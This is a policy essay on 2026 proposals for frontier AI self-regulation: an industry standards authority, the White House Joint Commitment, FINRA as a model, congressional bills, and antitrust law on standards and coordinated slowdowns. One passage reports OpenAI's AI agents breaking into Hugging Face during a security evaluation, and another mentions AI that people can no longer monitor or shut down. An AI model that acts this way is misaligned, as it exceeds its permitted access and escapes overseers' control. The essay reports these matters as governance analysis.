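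The leading developers had a practical reason to want a regulator with published tests, since they might well prefer a strict regulator to an unpredictable one. In June the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time. OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, made a similar complaint in August, writing that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified (ARI, 2026).

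Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also published plans that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the three agreed on a lot. They all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release, a body that could restrict access to dangerous ones, and American leadership. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have. Amodei wanted a government agency that could block a release outright, much as the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether an aircraft may fly (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

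### The executive order that stalled

For a few weeks the White House seemed interested. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Bessent's plan would have given banks as well as technology companies a larger role in setting safety standards, because Wall Street was worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, thought America was already "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

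The SEC may seem an odd supervisor for AI. Fortune (2026) was not quite right to explain the choice by calling it the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a similar body for futures traders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees one that writes reliability standards for the power grid. In each case Congress passed a law for that industry. It has passed no such law for AI, and an executive order could not have fully made up for the lack of one.

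Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted a public-private body under federal supervision, but that plan failed, according to 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press. The representatives had been meeting regularly as a working group since July. The industry couldn't agree on the plan, and the government's priorities shifted. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and by the end of the summer officials had in effect shelved it.

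Some of the opposition came from within the industry. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against an industry standards body. Nobody has shown that this advice decided the matter.

### Three weeks in September

On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development. He also wanted AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, as The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported. The three companies had already been discussing a standards body for that purpose. Gomez's attack on the "cartel" appeared the next day. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed the talks, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said they had been going on for weeks.

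On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were pressing ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's summary of the reports, the Authority would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce them.

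The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about running the body. Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then advised the White House on AI policy until June 2026. He would know both the industry and the administration, but choosing him would be unlikely to reassure critics who worry about people moving between the two. Nearly all of these details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. OpenAI publicly confirmed only that the companies were working on a standards body.

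By early December none of the three appears to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to chair the SEC and so has experience supervising FINRA, but that doesn't mean the task force will revive the July plan.

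### The Joint Commitment

Five days after the news about the Authority, the chief executives of several AI companies met Trump at the White House and made a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, signed it, as did Nvidia, which is best known for selling chips to the others. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

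Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company promises controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It gives the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into computer systems. Outside auditors assess the company's work, and an independent board committee reviews progress reports on the controls.

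Under the four parts of the accord, each company checks itself, with help from auditors and directors. Google gets no right to inspect OpenAI, and no joint office receives the audits, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The lack of mutual oversight may be why Zuckerberg, who had reportedly opposed a common standards body, was willing to sign the accord and explain it to the press.

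The value of the fourth part depends on how independent a board committee can be. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace troublesome directors. Audits raise similar doubts. Duball describes the assessment requirements as broad, so much would depend on which auditors a company hires, which systems it lets them see and whether it publishes their findings.

The White House announced no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

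A broken promise can still have legal consequences in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has often treated a false public promise about privacy or security as deception. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI but, as Duball noted, left out the Federal Trade Commission.

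Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start and said the companies would do more. Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. Duball quotes him as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

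### How FINRA works

Supporters of an AI standards body often mention FINRA, a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches for market manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals, and resolves disputes. A trade association could try to do some of this, but it would lack the public powers that FINRA uses to make firms obey.

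Those powers began with the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of securities dealers register with the SEC and police their own trade. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939 and merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

Membership is compulsory for almost any firm that wants to buy and sell securities for the public. A firm that resigned to escape a rule would have to give up most of its business.

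FINRA can't adopt whatever rules its members like, either. It files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes the text and invites comments. Most of the important rules then need the SEC's approval. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners inspect each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky it looks. They can demand documents and testimony between inspections, and someone who refuses to cooperate can lose the right to work in the industry. If FINRA finds a violation, it can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it.

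A firm that contests a charge gets a hearing. If it loses, it can appeal to another panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC also examines FINRA itself.

The AI plans have only parts of this arrangement:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Federal oversight, no statute named | None | None |
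| Who must take part | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Nobody at first, later every frontier developer selling in the US | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | SEC | Unspecified | No public authority | No public authority |
| Inspection | Regular examinations and power to demand records | Tests before release | Standards for tests and certified auditors | Outside auditors and a board committee |
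| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails | Not set out | None |
| Appeals | Internal panel, SEC, federal court | Unspecified | None reported | None |

The Authority's founders could fill some of these gaps by contract. For example, members could agree in advance to pay fines or let an arbitrator settle disputes. But a company could refuse to sign, or leave when a test went badly. The Authority would probably have the least influence over a reckless developer that didn't value its approval.

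The companies also could not easily obtain FINRA's powers while staying free of supervision. American courts allow a private body to help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control over it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the expulsion. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA had too much unsupervised power. If even FINRA needs closer supervision, an Authority with no public supervisor is unlikely to get the legal right to keep a competitor's model off the market.

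### What went wrong at the NASD

A statute and a supervisor don't guarantee that a self-regulator will do its job. The NASD had both when it failed badly in the early 1990s.

At the time, the NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. A dealer bought shares at one price and sold them at a slightly higher one, keeping the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so dealers competing for customers should often have offered spreads of an eighth, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, so the spread was rarely below 25 cents and investors repeatedly paid too much.

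The pattern alone didn't prove that the dealers had colluded. Federal investigators then obtained recordings of phone calls in which traders pressured people who broke the convention by offering better prices.

In August 1996 the SEC reported that the NASD had evidence of the pricing convention by 1990 and had failed to investigate properly. The NASD had also been lax about dealers who refused to honour their quoted prices or reported trades late. Dealers had too much influence over its committees and its disciplinary process, so the firms it was meant to police helped decide how closely it investigated them. The SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry more power in its governance.

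The case gives some support to both sides of the argument over AI. Even under federal law, self-regulation allowed an apparent conspiracy against customers to go on for years, which should worry anyone who wants to try it without federal law. Yet the law also let the SEC investigate the NASD, punish it and force it to reorganise once the evidence came out. No agency would have equivalent power over the Authority if it ignored misconduct by its founders.

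Christie and Schultz could also find the problem from outside because they had data on the dealers' quotes. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI. The Authority would reportedly set rules for reporting incidents, but it is unclear whether the public or only the members would see the incident reports. An academic could check the Authority's work only if it published enough detail about individual incidents and tests.

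### Why developers might lead anyway

The best argument for the companies' plan is that few other people can do the work. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and co-authors Tabassi and Duffy examined the FINRA idea in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in July. They are wary of industry control but agree that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. They note that nobody, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at the scale a regulator would need. A new federal office would have to compete with the developers for staff while paying government salaries.

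Large-scale tests also need a lot of computing power, which the developers already have. And a private body can revise a test as soon as its members agree. Changes to a formal regulation usually have to go through public comment first, and developers may release another generation of models in the meantime.

The lack of agreement in Congress strengthens the case for industry standards. On the day of the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fast technological change had made the legislative ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and that agreement remained "elusive". If the realistic choice for 2027 is between industry standards and no common standards, even someone who distrusts the developers might accept the industry standards. A shared definition of a reportable incident, for example, would be useful to a future regulator regardless of who wrote it.

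But expertise inside a company helps only if managers act on it. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Duball cites a New York Times report that months earlier OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. The staff who understood the danger most needed outside standards that their managers could not overrule, and a body that OpenAI helps to run may not be strong enough to provide them.

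### The objections

Gomez's charge that the leading labs form a cartel is partly a complaint about who gets a seat on the standards body. The dispute is also over "who gets to participate", according to a comment quoted in The Straits Times.

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit production, fix prices or divide up a market. Companies that merely use the same test for biological weapons do none of these things. A coordinated slowdown is closer to a cartel, because the companies would agree to release new products later than they otherwise would. Hassabis's July proposal included the power to coordinate a slowdown, but the body would have had federal oversight. Without that oversight, the decision would rest with rivals who might profit from it. The charge of a cartel therefore became more serious between July and September, even if nobody's intentions had changed. None of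 the reports on the Authority mentions a power to coordinate a slowdown, and its founders could answer part of Gomez's objection by ruling one out.

They could answer another part by opening the board to outsiders. Hassabis's plan included seats for independent experts and open-source developers, and it exempted weaker models from testing, which might well include Cohere's. It isn't known whether the Authority would keep either feature. The exemption also wouldn't help a small company much if its customers insisted on the Authority's certificate.

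Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects even to a well-designed private body if it has final authority over the standards. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that the labs' technical knowledge should inform federal rules, but says companies that might benefit from weak oversight can't write their own rules. It points to developers that weakened their safety commitments over the previous year or allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had set. ARI wants mandatory standards that a government authority ultimately sets and enforces.

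The Authority would improve on the self-written frameworks in one way, because a developer can rewrite its own framework alone but would have to persuade its rivals before weakening a common standard. Rivals might refuse so that a competitor still bears the cost of a strict rule, or they might agree at once because a weaker standard would save them all money. The outcome would depend a good deal on whether board members other than the developers could vote.

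### Conditions for a credible body

Before the companies dropped federal oversight, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable if its designers got the details right. They were less impressed by FINRA's safeguard against industry control, a rule that public governors must outnumber industry governors. Public members can also acquire conflicts of interest, and a board can drift towards the industry's view while still meeting the rule.

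Nguyen and colleagues would therefore split the work among separate organisations. One would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence that process. The industry would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs AI benchmarks. Independent institutions would carry out the tests. They suggest pairing an organisation such as RAND, which has long done classified research, with one such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has expertise in civil rights.

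This is a much stricter separation than Hassabis proposed. Under his plan, a single body funded mostly by industry would write the tests and help run them. Neutral funding would be hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would pay, and the obvious candidates are Congress, which moves slowly, and foundations, which have their own interests. The cost might be manageable, though, because writing definitions is far cheaper than running large models.

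They would also make companies promise money and access together, for several years at a time. At present, a developer usually decides release by release what outside testers may see, under a confidentiality agreement. It could punish a critical tester by offering less access the next time. A long contract would make this harder, especially if it covered unreleased models that the company uses internally. The incidents that worry people most may involve those models.

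Some test results would be dangerous in themselves. Unlike a routine FINRA inspection, an AI test might produce instructions for a cyberattack. The testing body would also have early access to every leading model, which would make it a tempting target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want rules on secrecy in place before the first dangerous result arrives. Ratings would be public, the developer would receive confidential findings, and a small group of officials would see the classified details. Without such rules, they fear, officials will classify more and more, and the public will learn very little.

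Nguyen and colleagues' advice on measurement conflicts with Hassabis's plan, which was to make a model pass a test before release. They argue that a certificate for one model on one date can quickly become misleading, because developers keep changing their models and the science of testing is immature. They would instead certify a company's methods and its continuous monitoring, and admit openly that early results are provisional. But a company can follow an approved process and still release a dangerous model, so a regulator may need some way to stop a particular release, even if the test is imperfect.

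Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluation to be a profession with stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that testers don't treat the job as a step towards a better-paid one at a developer. Finally, they would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups and set aside money for work on issues such as privacy. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are unlikely to accept an American industry body as the judge of what is safe, and the public may not trust a body that tests for bioweapons but ignores jobs and inequality.

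Reports on the Authority don't mention neutral funding, guaranteed access or seats for foreign governments. The Authority could still adopt all three before it opens. The certified auditors would be a first step toward independent testing, provided the companies didn't control certification.

### Putting public authority on top

Congress could put a public regulator above the industry, as it did for securities dealers in 1938. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, described three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They would supply much of what the Authority lacks, including a legal basis and the power to block a model.

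The proposals differ in how early and how deeply the government would step in. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves developers more room to decide how to be safe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, as Amodei suggested in July with his comparison to aviation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

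Under liability, a court can make the developer pay after someone has been harmed, so a regulator doesn't have to spot the danger in advance, as the other tools require. The prospect of paying gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that no official thought to test for. Liability works poorly for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't cover the damage, which is one reason to have approval or inspection as well.

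Amodei, too, now wants stronger public powers than the September plan included. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. The government could block risky training, not just the release of a finished model. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, so without a wait they might build a successor before anyone had properly tested its predecessor.

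A waiting period set by law looks considerably stronger than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which has a test of imminent danger. It also goes further than the 12 September call for companies to coordinate among themselves, because it would bind a company that wanted to cheat, and the others would not have to trust one another.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). But several of the proposed rules would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone, and the waiting period would most affect companies that have very strong models to use in their research. Congress would still have to decide who counts as a frontier developer, how strong a model must be to trigger the wait and who pays the evaluators, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in each decision.

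Any of these laws would probably need Trump's signature. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the Authority opens early in 2027, it could have more than a year to establish its tests before the Act's federal regulator began work. The regulator might then find it easier to adopt those tests than to write new ones.

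## How shared safety rules can exclude rivals

If a federal regulator adopted the Authority's tests, companies that had no part in writing them would have to pass them too. That could put some of these companies at a serious disadvantage, even if the tests were the same for everyone and written in good faith.

### Why one rule can cost some companies more

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. A developer that has to test a model for bioweapons skills, write a safety report and hire an auditor pays roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on compliance. A company with $100 million would spend 20%, which is more than most businesses make in profit. The large company could recover the money through a price rise too small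 for most customers to notice, while the small one would have to charge a fifth more without losing customers.

A large company can benefit from such a rule even though it pays for it too. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs". Suppose the rule in the example drives the small company out of business, and the large one picks up half of its sales, worth $50 million a year. If half of that is profit, the large company gains $25 million a year from a rule that costs it $20 million. Unlike a price war, the rule doesn't require the company to sell at a loss first, and it keeps deterring newcomers for as long as it lasts.

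A company that sincerely wanted safer AI would also pay the same $20 million, so a developer's willingness to pay for a strict rule doesn't show whether it is acting in the public interest.

Rules can also favour the way their authors already work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on servers they control, so they can monitor requests and block dangerous ones. If a standard required such monitoring, they would have to change little. A company that installs models on its customers' own computers, as banks and defence ministries often prefer, might have to redesign its product.

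Shared safety rules could most hurt developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) explains that outside monitoring can't restrain these models, and that users can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. A rule requiring developers to be able to monitor or withdraw every model would in effect ban open release. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain, but there is also a good safety argument for such a rule, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies. A narrower rule might ban open release only for models that are, say, too good at designing pathogens.

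Whoever issues the certificates has power too, even if the written standard is fair. Certifiers decide how to read an ambiguous requirement, whose model to test first and how long to take. A three-month delay could seriously hurt a newcomer, because competitors in this industry are often only months apart.

### What size thresholds change

Lawmakers can avoid some of this by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law places its heaviest duties only on companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress from June 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

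The table keeps the illustrative cost of $20 million and adds an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% of revenue | 0.04% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $400 million | 5% | Nothing |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

The exemption spares the smallest company, but a company that grows from $400 million to $600 million owes the full $20 million. Its owners might prefer to keep it small or sell it to a larger competitor. Legislators could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

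Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A startup with billions from investors but no product yet could train a very powerful model and still be exempt. A smaller developer can also gain some of a stronger model's abilities at much lower cost through distillation, which means training a model on the stronger one's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Anthropic's Fable when it developed its Kimi K3 model. A threshold based on what a model can do, like the one Hassabis proposed, would cover such models, but it would also put the cost back on small companies. And no threshold helps a company that has outgrown the exemption and faces tests its competitors designed around their own products.

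### What American competition law allows

Competition law gives excluded companies some protection. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a developer that tightens its own safety rules without consulting anyone doesn't break it.

Almost any business deal restrains trade a little, so courts ask whether an agreement does so unreasonably. They usually apply the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means companies can't defend them by pointing to good motives or results. Agreements between competitors to limit output normally belong in this group, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Anyone who loses money because of an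 illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss.

Courts usually judge agreements on standards under the rule of reason, because a standard can help customers compare products or make products work together. According to a legal guide on JD Supra, a standard isn't illegal merely because some competitors can't meet it.

Congress gave standards organisations extra protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the government of its work pays only the actual loss if it is found liable. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The planned Authority might not meet these conditions, since the reports so far mention three founders and no appeals. Even if it did, the Act wouldn't protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because it doesn't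 cover the companies that take part in a standards organisation.

A dispute over security software is an unusually close precedent. In 2018 NSS Labs, which tested such software, sued Symantec and other makers, alleging that they had used a standards group to boycott testers who didn't follow the group's rules. The Justice Department told the court what it thought counts as a balance of interests under the 2004 Act, and Competition Policy International (2019) considered that view too narrow. The case never reached trial. If AI developers wrote rules for the outside evaluators who test their models, an evaluator they refused to work with might bring a similar claim.

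Companies also cannot rely on safety as a defence. Felstead cites a 1978 case about an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could still argue that common tests help competition by helping customers choose a safe model. They would have much more trouble arguing that they should compete less because competition makes AI dangerous.

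### The boiler and conduit cases

In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel won a major customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel's version waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that bubbles and surges wouldn't set it off. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The code was advisory, but most states had written it into law.

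*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) reports that James and some colleagues then met the committee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, and planned with him a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a delay was acceptable. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME passed the letter to Hardin to answer, without knowing that he had helped to write it. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead and said that such devices gave "no positive assurance" of acting in time. McDonnell & Miller then showed it to Hydrolevel's potential customers.

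ASME later issued a correction, but many customers still believed that Hydrolevel's device violated the code, and the company went bankrupt. Before the bankruptcy, James had admitted his part in the letter at a Senate hearing, and Hydrolevel had then sued. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, settled for $75,000. ASME refused to settle because it didn't think it should be held responsible for volunteers who had acted without permission.

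The Supreme Court ruled against ASME in 1982, by a vote of six to three according to Ballotpedia. The law review comment *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability* explains that an association is liable if outsiders have reason to think its officers speak for it, even when the officers act for their own benefit. Hoke puts the final judgment against ASME at $4.5 million.

A misleading interpretation of the boiler code was enough to ruin Hydrolevel, even though the code itself hadn't changed. An AI standards body would constantly face similar questions of interpretation, such as whether an unfamiliar safeguard does the same job as the usual one. If it let one developer's employees rule on a competitor's product, the body itself might have to pay damages.

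The other case, Allied Tube v. Indian Head, was about conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Nearly all of it was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began selling a plastic version. The company asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow plastic in its National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a majority vote at the annual meeting.

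Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies decided to pack the meeting. According to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone brought 155, including the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal, saying the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

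A jury found Allied liable and set the damages at $3.8 million before trebling. It accepted that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes when a high-rise building burned. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process and could have objected in a less harmful way. By 1984 the Code allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys, which dealt with the worry about high-rises without a complete ban.

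Allied's main defence was that it had been lobbying. Under a rule called the Noerr doctrine, competitors may campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt another company. Allied argued that the same protection should cover its actions because so many governments copied the Code. In 1988 the Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to two, because no government had given the association official authority and some of those who voted on the Code had a financial interest in the result.

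AI developers could jointly ask Congress for a law that would put a rival out of business, and competition law would generally protect them. But if they wrote the same requirement into the Authority's standards and controlled the vote, they could be liable for the harm it caused in the market, even if they expected a regulator to adopt it later. The Court also noted that companies face closer scrutiny when they jointly enforce a standard than when they only agree on one. An Authority with the power to discipline a reckless developer would therefore run a greater legal risk than one that only published advice.

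### The 2026 class action

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower development, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now known, in a federal court in Northern California. The suit is over the proposed slowdown rather than a standard. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Cheyenne Hunt, a lawyer; Charles Buist and Nick Spetsas, Florida attorneys; and Christine Bullock, a California resident. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

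The subscribers say that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, and that they made most of it on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers trace the agreement back to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked for government help to slow automated AI development. They say their paid subscriptions will be worth less if the products improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

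According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Supreme Court drew roughly the same line in the conduit case. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies controlled its safety. That is an odd argument to make alongside the complaint that customers will get better AI too slowly.

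The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, it hasn't been enough to point out that competitors behaved alike. The plaintiffs could rely on a 1939 case in which the Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a common plan. Amodei issued something like an invitation, and the others replied, but agreeing with an essay is different from promising to delay a product. Huamani notes that Amodei's essay acknowledged the antitrust problem and proposed that the government mediate or at least enable talks between the labs, which suggests there was no deal yet. The private meetings that The Information reported would help the plaintiffs more if they had been about a slowdown rather than a standards body.

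Damages would also be hard to prove, because the subscribers would have to show what ChatGPT or Claude could have done without the alleged agreement.

The day after the filing, the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the Associated Press, and no court had yet ruled on the claims. Such a case would normally still be at an early stage in December, with the companies asking the judge to dismiss it.

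### The proposed exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Congress already had a bill that would go further, introduced on 23 July by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, with two members of the House. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the yearly defence bill.

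The Banks-Schiff bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers dangers that include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, AI that people can no longer monitor or shut down, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bill would let companies share information about these dangers and help one another deal with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice naming the danger and the restriction.

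If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed danger. The bill's definition of "exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed this test, or one that was likely to increase the dangers overall.

Just Security's article makes the fullest case for the exemption. Its writers aren't neutral, since they developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. They argue that a company that spends longer on safety loses ground to its competitors, and that antitrust law discourages the companies from solving this together. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. If only one company restricted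 a new model to trusted partners, Chinese developers could distil a similar model from another company. But if all the companies agreed to restrict access, their agreement could look like an illegal limit on output.

Companies also have less guidance than they used to. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and only began asking for views on new ones in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. A company can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. The uncertainty may hurt small firms most. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) told the agencies that when the law is unclear, a startup's only rational choice may be to give up a lawful project. The firm invests in startups, but its point is sound, because a legal review is another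 fixed cost that small firms are less able to afford.

A pause is especially hard to reconcile with current law. Felstead points out that a pause works only if companies commit to it, monitor one another and punish cheating, and each of these steps would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

Congress has done something similar before. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said competition law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained nervous because the statement didn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. A 2015 law gave them firmer protection. That law covered sharing information and assistance, but the Banks-Schiff bill would also let competitors agree to hold back products.

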